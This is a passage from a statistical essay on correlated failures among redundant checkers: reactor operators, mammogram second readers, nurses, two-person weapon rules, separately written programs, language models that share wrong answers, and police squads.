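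Yang and Park also looked for factors that predict the value of *a*, evidently using more pairs than the eight they list. Working in different areas of the control interface lowered it by 26 percentage points, and a different type of task lowered it by 40, while a change of mental activity, such as from diagnosis to action, raised it by 28. These results have the same problems as the estimates they are based on. Each student also performed both steps of a pair alone, so the experiment provides evidence about people repeating their own mistakes, and only indirect evidence about whether a colleague would catch them.

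### The first error or the shared circumstances

Boring distinguishes direct dependence, in which the outcome of one task affects the next, from indirect dependence, in which something else, such as stress, affects both. THERP's five equations mainly describe direct dependence. In Boring's own framework, only shared circumstances link errors. Stress takes time to build after an alarm and persists after the alarm is over, so an operator may err on a later task even when every earlier one went well. Boring offers the framework as a plan for computer simulations and has no data to test it.

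Operators who share a badly written procedure can make the same error even when neither influences the other. Suppose that 1 procedure in 100 is badly written, and that operators err 9% of the time with a bad procedure and 0.01% of the time with a good one. The overall error rate is then about 0.001. After one operator errs, there is a 90% chance that the procedure is bad, so a second operator using it will err about 8% of the time. That rate is between THERP's low and moderate dependence levels, although the first operator's mistake had no effect on the second operator. Replacing the second operator with a better-rested one would help little, but giving the second operator a separately written procedure would bring the rate back to about 0.001.

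Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, use the same reasoning but keep both mechanisms. In what they call static dependence, which is a common-cause failure, the first failure is evidence about a cause that was already there, as with the bad procedure. In dynamic dependence, which is propagation, the first failure changes the conditions for the next task, for example by using up time or confusing the crew. Their calculation updates the probability of each shared condition after the first outcome, then uses it to recompute the probability of the second error. An analyst must supply a probability for every condition, which is more demanding than choosing one of five levels.

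An error can also make a later error less likely. In *Human Failure Event Dependence*, Herberger and Boring (2016) give the example of an operator whose failure to start pump A makes them more likely to start pump B. THERP's equations leave out this negative dependence. The omission makes little difference when errors are rare, because two independent errors with a probability of 0.001 each occur together only once in a million times, and negative dependence can reduce the joint probability by no more than that. It matters more when each person errs often. Herberger and Boring also point out that the overall probabilities of two errors limit how often one can follow the other. If the first has a probability of 0.01 and the second has an overall probability of 0.001, the second can accompany at most one in ten of the first. THERP's moderate dependence level would put it at one in seven, which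 exceeds that limit.

A newer NRC method, which Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) set out in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, treats dependence as a change in the circumstances of the second task. The analyst first checks for five possible links between the tasks: the same equipment or function, closeness in time, the same people, the same place and the same procedure. If none applies, the tasks are independent. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022), in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, reserve complete dependence for cases where both tasks use one procedure, the first probably failed because of a fault in it, and nobody can correct the fault between the tasks. If the tasks are linked but not completely dependent, the analyst can run a quick screening or rework the error probability in detail.

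In the screening, each way the first failure could impair the second task adds a probability. If the failure leaves the crew with a mistaken picture of the plant, for instance, it adds 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on severity. With k = 0.001, one link at 0.05 gives a second error probability of 0.051, exactly THERP's low level. Links at 0.05 and 0.1 together give 0.146, almost the same as THERP's moderate level. In these cases the newer method changes the reasons an analyst must give much more than it changes the numbers. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' model, it ignores any benefit from an earlier success. The NRC published the method as a research letter, which does not bind plants.

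### Second readers of mammograms

Hospitals have better data than control rooms on whether a second person is influenced by the first or merely faces the same difficult case. In English breast screening, two specialists examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for tests, and other readers settle any disagreement. At some centres the software hides the first decision from the second reader. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared hiding the first decision with showing it, using data on 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The first decision was hidden for 34% of the women.

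When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not recall her, the second did in about 2.3% of cases either way. Second readers therefore seemed to copy some recalls, but seeing that the first reader had not recalled a woman made no measurable difference.

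Most of the agreement remained when readers worked separately. Calculated from the raw counts, the correlation between two readers' recall decisions is about 0.62 with the first decision hidden and 0.66 with it visible. The readers did not agree only because both were right, since about three-quarters of the women whom both separate readers recalled had no cancer that further tests could find. Two specialists with similar training are very likely to agree when they look at the same picture.

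Cooper and colleagues did not assign women or centres to the two arrangements at random. The first readers, who could not have copied anyone, also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader worked blind (5.09% against 5.35%). Part of the difference between the arrangements may therefore come from the centres. However, the analysis adjusted for centre and reader, and six centres that used both arrangements showed a similar reduction in overall recalls.

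A recall corresponds to an alarm, though, and a guard's employer usually worries more about misses. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read by two radiologists working separately. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found 82 more. A further review found 6, and another 162 were found before the next screening. If all 866 were visible on the original X-rays, the first readers missed 250, or 29%. Second readers who missed 29% independently would have caught about 178 of those 250, rather than 82. Assuming that both readers were equally good, ρ for their misses is 0.54, slightly above THERP's high level.

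That figure assumes that all 162 later cancers were visible at the screening, but some had probably not grown enough for anyone to see. If only half were visible, ρ falls to 0.38, and if none were, the dependence disappears. The radiologists also shared information besides the X-ray, because they could see whether the technician who took it would have recalled the woman.

Seniority also affects agreement. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 Scottish examinations in which the second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Across 81 pairs of readers, the second reader agreed more often with a more experienced first reader and less often with a less experienced one. They found no resulting change in the number of cancers detected, but the study had only 11 readers and did not record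 which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

Nurses who double-check each other's medicines seldom do so independently. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes one set of observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse had already told or shown the second what to expect, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. An older comparison, reported in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, did find a benefit, with 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. These figures imply that the second nurse prevented only 29% of the errors that would otherwise have reached patients.

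### Two-person rules for weapons

The American armed forces require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other. Launch procedures that require two officers to act together use the same principle. Assume each officer has a 0.001 probability of accepting an invalid order and the same probability of wrongly rejecting a valid one. If they err independently, one in a million invalid orders gets through, and about 2,000 in a million valid orders fail. With THERP's high dependence, these figures become about 500 and 1,500 in a million. Dependence therefore makes the rule worse at stopping invalid orders but makes valid orders more likely to be carried out. The 0.001 is borrowed from reactor operators and does not measure the reliability of launch crews.

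Two lessons from hospitals and control rooms probably apply to honest mistakes with weapons. First, each officer should check the order against the original message before learning what the other has concluded, because an officer who knows a colleague's answer may simply confirm it. Second, any fault in the message will still affect both officers. In the mammogram data, hiding the first decision removed only a small part of the agreement, because both readers still saw the same picture. A forged order that passes the authentication procedure meets the NRC's description of complete dependence, unless someone has time to correct the error. Analysts using the NRC method look for both a person outside the crew and a recovery step in the procedure that could allow this. At a launch site, this would mean confirmation over a second channel, from people who did not handle the first message.

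A difference in rank is harder to remove, since a crew normally has a commander. Asking the junior officer to report first would at least keep the senior's opinion from influencing the junior's initial judgement. Even with a second channel, each person may relax because the other is there, which researchers on nursing checks call diffusion of responsibility.

The evidence is much weaker for deliberate misuse, which the second person is also there to prevent. The radiologists, nurses and student operators were all trying to get the answer right. An officer who intends to misuse a weapon can wait for a sympathetic partner, deceive an inattentive one or threaten an unwilling one, and none of these is the kind of lapse k describes. Records of police officers who broke rules together are more relevant, but an analyst still has to separate the influence of colleagues from the effect of a shared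 posting.

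## Separately built programs and language models that fail on the same inputs

A spare pump protects a reactor against wear in the first pump, but a second copy of a faulty program gives the same wrong answer as the first. In the 1970s software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and a vote chooses the output. The method helps most if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Its supporters assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

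Programmers who work on the same problem without meeting are like radiologists who read the same mammogram without seeing each other's decisions. Programs are easier to study than radiologists, because an experimenter can run them on a million cases and know the right answer to each.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that reads radar reflections, checks them against fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor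 missile.

Each program first had to pass 200 random cases, a different set for each student. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. Only one of these outputs was the launch decision, so a program could fail a case and still make the right launch decision.

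Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. The average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, though one program accounted for half of all the failures. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

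Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on every one of those inputs. The Irvine program had 936 failures in all, so by chance the two would probably never have failed on the same input. Another Virginia program failed 71 times, and the same two Irvine programs failed on all 71 inputs.

Some students made the same mistakes in geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a line by computing the angle they form and checking whether it is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Shared mistakes did not always cause programs to fail on the same inputs, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves,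 which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. This caused each of their programs to fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight inputs caused more than one of them to fail for this reason.

The measures of dependence that engineers use for pumps give different results here. Fleming's β is zero, because no input defeated all 27 programs. Of the 16,461 inputs on which at least one program failed, 92% defeated exactly one. Two programs picked at random failed together on an average of 13 inputs in a million. That is 36 times the rate expected if they failed independently, but the pairwise correlation is only about 0.018. When failures are this rare, chance alone almost never produces a joint failure, so a tiny correlation multiplies the joint rate many times. The 0.018 is within IEC 61508's range for the β of deliberately diverse programmable equipment, though the shared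 causes here were not lethal shocks.

Voting still helped. If a vote among three programs fails whenever two of them do, Knight and Leveson's counts imply that three randomly chosen programs would have failed on an average of 37 inputs in a million. That is one-nineteenth of the average single program's failure rate, though a vote among three independent programs would have failed on only 1 input in a million. Since no input caused more than eight programs to fail, a vote among any 17 of them would have been right on all million cases.

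Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their work had been described inaccurately. The original paper had already dealt with the objection that the programmers were students. Many had worked in industry, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other problems.

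Nobody can repeat the test on the programs that matter most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable software. If two programs each fail on one input in ten million, independence predicts one joint failure in 100 trillion inputs. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, a million tests would almost certainly not produce a joint failure.

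### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a theory of why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. It treats the programmers who write the versions as a random sample from all the programmers who might have been hired. Each input x then has a difficulty θ(x), the share of that whole population whose programs would fail on it.

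Suppose a program receives only two inputs, A and B, equally often. One programmer in 1,000 would mishandle A and 19 in 1,000 would mishandle B, so a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on average once in 100 inputs. Two programmers working separately both fail on A with probability 0.001², or 1 in a million, and on B with probability 0.019², or 361 in a million. Their programs therefore fail together on average 181 times in a million, compared with 0.01², or 100 in a million, if their failures were independent overall. The failures are independent on each input, but a failure by one program makes it more likely that the input was B, which the other program is also more likely to mishandle.

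The same holds for any set of inputs. If Q is the average of θ over the inputs, then

P(both fail) = Q² + Var(θ)

In the example, the variance of θ is 0.009², which is the extra 81 in a million. A variance can't be negative, so authors from one pool never do better on average than independent authors, and they do equally well only if every input is equally hard.

How often programs fail together depends heavily on how uneven the difficulty is. Suppose each program still fails on 1 occasion in 100, but nobody mishandles A, half of all programmers mishandle B, and B turns up on 1 occasion in 50. Two programs now both fail on 5,000 occasions in a million, and ten programs all fail on about 20. If B instead turns up on 1 occasion in 100 and every programmer mishandles it, any number of programs will all fail together on 10,000 occasions in a million.

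The same model therefore covers guards at a gate who face a foggy night or a forged order. If θ is the probability that a member fails on a given input, the rate at which all m members fail together is the average of θ^m over inputs. As m grows, this rate falls towards the probability of an input on which every member fails. In Knight and Leveson's data, no input caused more than 30% of the programs to fail, so a vote among many programs would have worked.

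In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to teams that use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = Q₁Q₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

A covariance can be negative. Suppose programmers who use a second method find A hard and B easy, so the two failure rates are swapped. A pair of programs, one by each method, then fails together on 19 occasions in a million (0.001 × 0.019), fewer than the 100 expected under independence. To benefit, a planner has to find methods that fail on opposite inputs. Methods that only look different may fail on the same inputs, in which case the covariance is as large as before.

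The theory suggests that recruiting security forces from different regions helps only if recruits from those regions differ in which orders they find hard to carry out or which deceptions they find hard to detect.

### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

AI systems that write code have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 23 language models in place of students. Most of the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and they ran inside five coding tools. Each model received the 1986 specification word for word and wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-case screen and went on to a million tests.

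| Per million inputs | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The AI-written programs were individually more reliable than the students' programs, but groups of three did worse. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19 for the students' programs and 3 for the AI agents' programs. Both experiments used random inputs and the same definition of failure, but they had different reference programs and may have drawn the inputs differently, so the comparison is only approximate. Shape of Code notes that later studies of human programmers found much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson did.

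Writing the programs in different languages did not help. Shape of Code counted joint failures separately for each language and found 426 in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust. Only 429 inputs caused joint failures in total, so at least 416 of them must have made two or more programs fail in every language. Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts this if the choice of language does not change which inputs are hard.

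Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible voting groups of three programs. Of these, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 inputs each, which is nearly all the inputs on which any group failed. These totals are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs sharing the same faults and the other 30 not having them. In that case, 5,406 groups would have at least two faulty members, close to the number that failed. If this is right, a buyer's choice of programs mattered far more than having three of them.

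Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had rejected ambiguity as the cause of their students' common faults because they had corrected the specification with the help of an earlier experiment. The students could also email questions, and any answer that revealed a general flaw went to everyone.

An ambiguous specification also makes the results harder to interpret. If 18 programs follow one reading of a sentence and the reference program follows another, the experiment records 18 failures, even though the reading those programs follow may be reasonable. An ambiguous standing order causes the same problem in an army. If several units interpret the order alike but differently from headquarters, an investigator who knows only what headquarters meant will blame the units.

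### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models using their published answers to multiple-choice questions. The data covered 349 models on 12,032 questions from one leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

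On the smaller leaderboard, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the larger one, pairs agreed on 42%, while random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they differed in company and architecture. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

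This measure is the chance that two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas the pairwise correlation ρ measures how often their errors coincide. Both matter for a vote. If two of three models are wrong but give different answers, no answer has a majority and the system can report a disagreement, but if they give the same wrong answer, they outvote the third.

Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement, because question-writers include wrong options meant to tempt people. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general, and counted only agreement beyond that. On their scale,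 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

They also compared how the models write by compressing pairs of the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The pairs of models with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for shared wrong answers, and the least similar scored 0.086. A planner could therefore reduce shared errors by choosing models that write differently, but even the least similar models shared more errors than expected by chance.

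A simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to the failure of a whole group. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions and assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random and independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so part of the gap may reflect correct rejections. Even so, applying to 20 firms gave applicants much less protection against being rejected everywhere than 20 independent decisions would have.

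### Problems that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen calls this rate β, but it is not the beta factor. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). If the models failed independently, all 67 would miss the same problem about once in 10²⁰ problems, even if each model missed half of them.

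The rate at which all the models fail together limits what any combination of them can achieve. A vote, or a system that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, can only return an answer that some model gave, so it is wrong whenever they all are. The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, and no method of choosing among the 67 models could have solved more than 94.8%.

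Chen then asked whether the correlations between pairs of models could have predicted the 5.2% all-fail rate. The standard method gives each model a score on each problem, partly shared with the other models and partly its own, and counts the model as wrong if its score falls below a threshold. The correlation between these scores, called the tetrachoric correlation, has to be inferred from the right and wrong answers. It was 0.78, higher than the 0.53 between the right-or-wrong marks themselves. The method predicts an all-fail rate of 2.1% using 0.78 for every pair, and 2.3% using a separate correlation for each pair.

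The observed rate is about 2.5 times the first prediction. An earlier version of Chen's analysis found a 32-fold excess because it used 0.53 in the formula instead of 0.78, which he now reports as an error. The prediction is exact for two models and gets steadily worse as more are added.

| Task | Models | All models wrong | Rate | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 2.5 |
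| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 8.3 |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 3.1 |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | under 3% | none |

Chen warns against reading much into the 8.3, which falls to 3.3 if the harder problems are assumed to have the same underlying correlation as the first set. The programming result rests on only five problems. For the first set, the excess over the prediction is about ten problems, so a few errors in the answer key would matter. Each error makes every correct model look wrong on the same problem. Chen's grading also misread some models' answers until he corrected it.

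How often all the models fail together depends heavily on the form of the question. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong about three times in ten million. Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the options and had five models judge the answers. All the models failed on 10 of these questions (12.7%), whereas they had never all failed on a question when given the options. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Likewise, a group of sentries who must each say yes or no to a visitor is less likely to fail together than a group of staff officers who must each work out a plan, because some of the sentries will be right by luck.

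Chen also found that errors correlated at 0.80 across repeated samples from the best model, compared with 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy. Ghanem and Al-Bander's declared share of 0.90 for reviewers from one model family is a different quantity, but this result suggests that a high value was reasonable. Changing providers made less difference. On a mixed set of questions, the correlation was 0.53 for pairs of models from the same provider and 0.46 for pairs from different providers. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

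### Why pairs cannot settle the all-fail rate

Chen's predictions failed for a reason that a better formula could not have fixed. For groups of three or more, the failure rates of the members and of every pair do not determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three guards each fail half the time, in one of three patterns:

| Pattern | Each guard fails | Each pair fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
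| The guards fail independently | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Either nobody fails or exactly two do | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Either exactly one fails or all three do | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In each of the last two patterns, the four possible outcomes are equally likely. An inspector who compares only two guards at a time will find ρ = 0 in every pattern and conclude that the guards are independent, even though all three may fail together a quarter of the time or never.

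Individual and pair failure rates do not determine how often all the guards fail together. Three guards can fail in eight combinations, counting the one in which nobody fails. The eight probabilities must add up to 1, so seven must be found. Three individual rates and three pair rates supply six of them, and the seventh is the rate at which all three fail. With 67 models, individual and pair rates supply only 2,278 of the roughly 10²⁰ numbers needed. Statisticians have long known this mathematics, and Chen does not claim it as new.

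Toeda's reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and any two of them both miss about 5%. The chance that all three miss a fault could therefore be anywhere from practically zero to 5%.

Chen attributes the excess to problems that every model fails, which in Eckhardt and Lee's terms are inputs where θ is 1. The bell-curve method has no such inputs, so its predicted all-fail rate falls towards zero as models are added, as long as their correlation is below 1. With a mixture that includes a small share of problems every model fails, the predicted rate levels off at that share. The data on 67 models fit the mixture better, though they can't prove that a 68th model would fail on the same 17 problems.

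Estimating how often a whole force will fail requires counting occasions on which the whole force was tested. Even good records of paired patrols or two-person crews cannot provide that estimate.

### A vote of three on chemical hazards

Voting has had less dramatic results on real tasks. In the hazard-code test by Tunctürk and colleagues, the vote of three language models failed once in 70 runs on the harder chemicals, while the best model on its own never failed. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. In the run where the vote failed, the connection to one model broke and one of the other two omitted a code, so that code had only one vote out of two, which is not a majority.

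The vote was therefore much safer than the worst model, but it gave no clear advantage over the best. Chen found that across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote did worse on average than the group's best member, by 2 percentage points on an easy set of questions and 10 on a hard one. Two weak members can outvote a strong one. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

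In Tunctürk and colleagues' experiment, joint failures were rarer than independence predicts, the opposite of what happened in the other experiments. The middle model failed on 7 of 69 runs and the worst on 30 of 70. If their failures had been independent, the two models would have failed together on about three runs, but they never did. On its face, this is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller hoped for.

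The evidence on whether the models fail independently is weak, as Tunctürk and colleagues themselves say. They ran each of the seven harder chemicals ten times, and a model that failed on a chemical once tended to fail on it again. All the middle model's failures came from one chemical and the worst model's from three others. If the failing chemicals had fallen at random, the two models would have failed on different chemicals four times in seven. Seventy runs on seven chemicals are closer to seven observations than to seventy, which is too few to show whether two models are independent. A test that shows ten sentries the same forged pass on ten successive days has the same defect.

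### People and models compared

Some evidence suggests that people are more independent of each other than language models are. The widest gap comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, scored 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

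Spiro cites the human range from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues rather than measuring it on these questions, and does not explain what the forecasters were predicting or how their errors were scored. The range should count as unconfirmed until someone traces it to data.

The definition of error also inflates the 0.77 correlation, because both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose events happen 40% of the time and two forecasters pick numbers unrelated to each other or to the outcome, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the outcome and 0.0625 for each forecaster's numbers, so the correlation between their errors is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.0625), or 0.79. A correlation of 0.77 could therefore come from models that have much or very little in common.

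People's errors, scored in the same way, would also share the outcome, but the outcome makes up less of the error when people forecast well. Metaculus's combined human forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. A low correlation between people's errors could therefore reflect skill more than independence. A fair comparison would score individual people on the same 568 questions and calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. The outcome is constant within each group, so the correlation would measure only agreement between the forecasts.

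However, the radiologists' misses in the previous section correlated at 0.54, assuming all the later cancers were visible, which is close to the 0.53 for the 67 models' errors on mathematics problems. The match is a coincidence, since the same kind of measurement gave 0.25 for models on the science questions. Correlation depends on the inputs as well as on the members of the group. If some cases are hard for everyone and the rest are easy, ρ will be high for almost any group of people or programs.

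The closest to a fair comparison comes from the launch-interceptor problem, on which the students' programs had a pairwise correlation of about 0.018. Ron and colleagues' results imply a correlation of at least 0.11 for AI agents. Every group of three programs that fails contains at least one pair that fails together, so the average pair must fail together at least a third as often as the average group fails. That is at least 44 inputs in a million, compared with 387 in a million for a single program. The sixfold gap comes from one small problem, and one cluster of faults may account for nearly all of it.

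People may also share errors with models. Spiro grouped the questions into five topics and compared how far the models and the Metaculus community leaned towards "yes" in each. For questions settled before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the correlation between the two across topics was 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models learned human biases from human writing. For later questions it was −0.28, but this was based on only 60 questions, and five topics are too few to make either correlation reliable. If Spiro is right about the earlier pattern, a person who checks a model's judgement will tend to miss the errors that the model learned from people.

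## Misconduct among police officers who work together

The operators, radiologists and programmers in the previous two sections were trying to do their jobs properly. Police misconduct files, which are among the largest records of armed employees, cover officers accused of breaking the state's rules. But they mix failures that harm the public, such as beating a prisoner, with failures that harm only the department, such as taking sick leave without being ill.

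*Identifying misconduct-committing officer crews in the Chicago police department* reviews an earlier Chicago study in which more than half of civilian complaints named more than one officer, and about 15% named more than two. At those shares, an officer named in a complaint was named alongside a colleague at least 70% of the time. This resembles the wider β of the Multiple Greek Letter model, but it isn't an estimate of β for the police, because a complainant may name both officers in a patrol car for what one of them did, and complaints omit officers who were present and did nothing wrong.

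The figure is much lower in Dallas, where Simpson and Kirk (2022), in *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, found that only 131 of 2,651 disciplinary incidents (5%) from 2010 to 2014 involved more than one of the officers they studied. Their data cover only misconduct that the department punished, and nearly all of it was administrative. Part of the gap between 5% and more than half must come from differences in what counts as a failure in each city's data.

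Complaints also concentrate on a few officers. In Chicago, about 17% of officers accounted for half of all complaints. Luck alone can produce such a figure, because if every officer drew complaints at the same rate, and the average was one each, about 20% of officers would account for half. The spread of the counts is better evidence that officers differ. The most common number of complaints was 1, the highest was 162 and the standard deviation was 11.2. If all officers had the same rate, the variance would equal the mean, so a standard deviation of 11.2 would require an average of about 125 complaints each. Rates therefore differ a great deal between officers, although part of the difference may come from the work they do.

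### Four explanations for clustering

Police officers may influence each other's conduct. A new officer who sees a partner hit a handcuffed suspect and go unpunished may conclude that such violence is acceptable. This is an example of propagation, and criminologists call the general idea social learning.

Officers who work together also share a posting and a commander, which affect them all directly. In Dallas, officers who had answered a call in a very poor neighbourhood were about 26% more likely to commit punished misconduct the next day, other things being equal. Two officers on the same beat would therefore have similar records even if neither influenced the other.

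A third explanation is selection. Aggressive officers may ask to work together, or a manager may put them in the same unit. Simpson and Kirk cite a 2011 paper by Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas, who argued that observational data on social networks generally cannot separate influence from people's tendency to associate with others like themselves.

Finally, detection may be uneven. *Disproportionality in Misconduct Cases in the Metropolitan Police Service* (2022), a report for MOPAC, the mayor's office that oversees London's police, traced the over-representation of front-line officers from ethnic minorities to the first step, where line managers decide whom to refer. Researchers gave supervisors invented scenarios and found their decisions inconsistent and subjective. In Dallas, Simpson and Kirk found higher rates of punished misconduct among Black and Hispanic officers than among White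 officers, but only when the allegation came from inside the department. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that a code of silence more often hides White officers' minor misconduct. Allegations from outside were rare, so the comparison between internal and external allegations is weak.

Uneven detection can make recorded misconduct correlate within squads even when officers offend independently. Suppose that 10% of officers break a rule each year, and that half of the sergeants report 90% of offences while the other half report 10%. The recorded rate is then 9% in some squads and 1% in others, and the records of two officers in the same squad have a correlation of about 0.03.

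### Troubled squads or spreading trouble

Counts of misconduct often cannot show whether incidents cluster because a few groups are high-risk or because of contagion, in which one incident makes the next more likely. Statisticians have known this since the first half of the twentieth century.

In the first version, misconduct spreads. Every squad starts with a 10% chance of a scandal in the first year. A squad that has one learns bad habits, and its chance in the second year rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. A squad that avoids one settles down, and its chance falls to 1 in 11, or 9%. In the second version, misconduct does not spread. Half of the squads have a 19% chance of a scandal every year, and the other half have a 1% chance.

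| Scandals | Squads if trouble spreads | Squads if rates are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 900 |
| First year only | 90 | 90 |
| Second year only | 90 | 90 |
| Both years | 20 | 20 |

The correlation between the two years is 0.09 in both versions. A third year of data would separate these particular versions slightly, but a statistician who may choose any spread of fixed rates can match the contagious version for any number of years. (The spread that works here is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9.)

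The two versions imply different policies. If misconduct spreads, preventing a scandal in a squad's first year also makes a later one less likely, whereas if rates are fixed, the chance of a later scandal stays the same until someone changes the squad. American criminologists have disagreed in this way over dismissing officers with many complaints. According to Simpson and Kirk, Aaron Chalfin and Jacob Kaplan estimated that removing them would reduce misconduct only modestly, and Michael Sierra-Arévalo and Andrew Papachristos replied that the reduction would be notable if officers influence each other.

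### The reflection problem

Data on who works with whom can show whether officers with badly behaved colleagues behave badly themselves, but may not show who influenced whom. The economist Charles Manski described this difficulty in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. Officers and their colleagues react to each other's conduct, so an analyst who sees them behave alike is in a similar position to someone who watches a person and a mirror image move together. Without knowing how mirrors work, the observer cannot tell which one causes the movement.

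Suppose that within any squad, each recruit draws one more complaint a year than each veteran. Squads made up only of recruits draw two more complaints per officer than squads made up only of veterans. Being a recruit explains one of the two, and something about the squad must explain the other. Let c be the effect of being a recruit, d the effect of working among recruits, and J the effect on an officer of one extra complaint per colleague. Averaging over a squad gives

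difference between squads = (c + d)/(1 − J)

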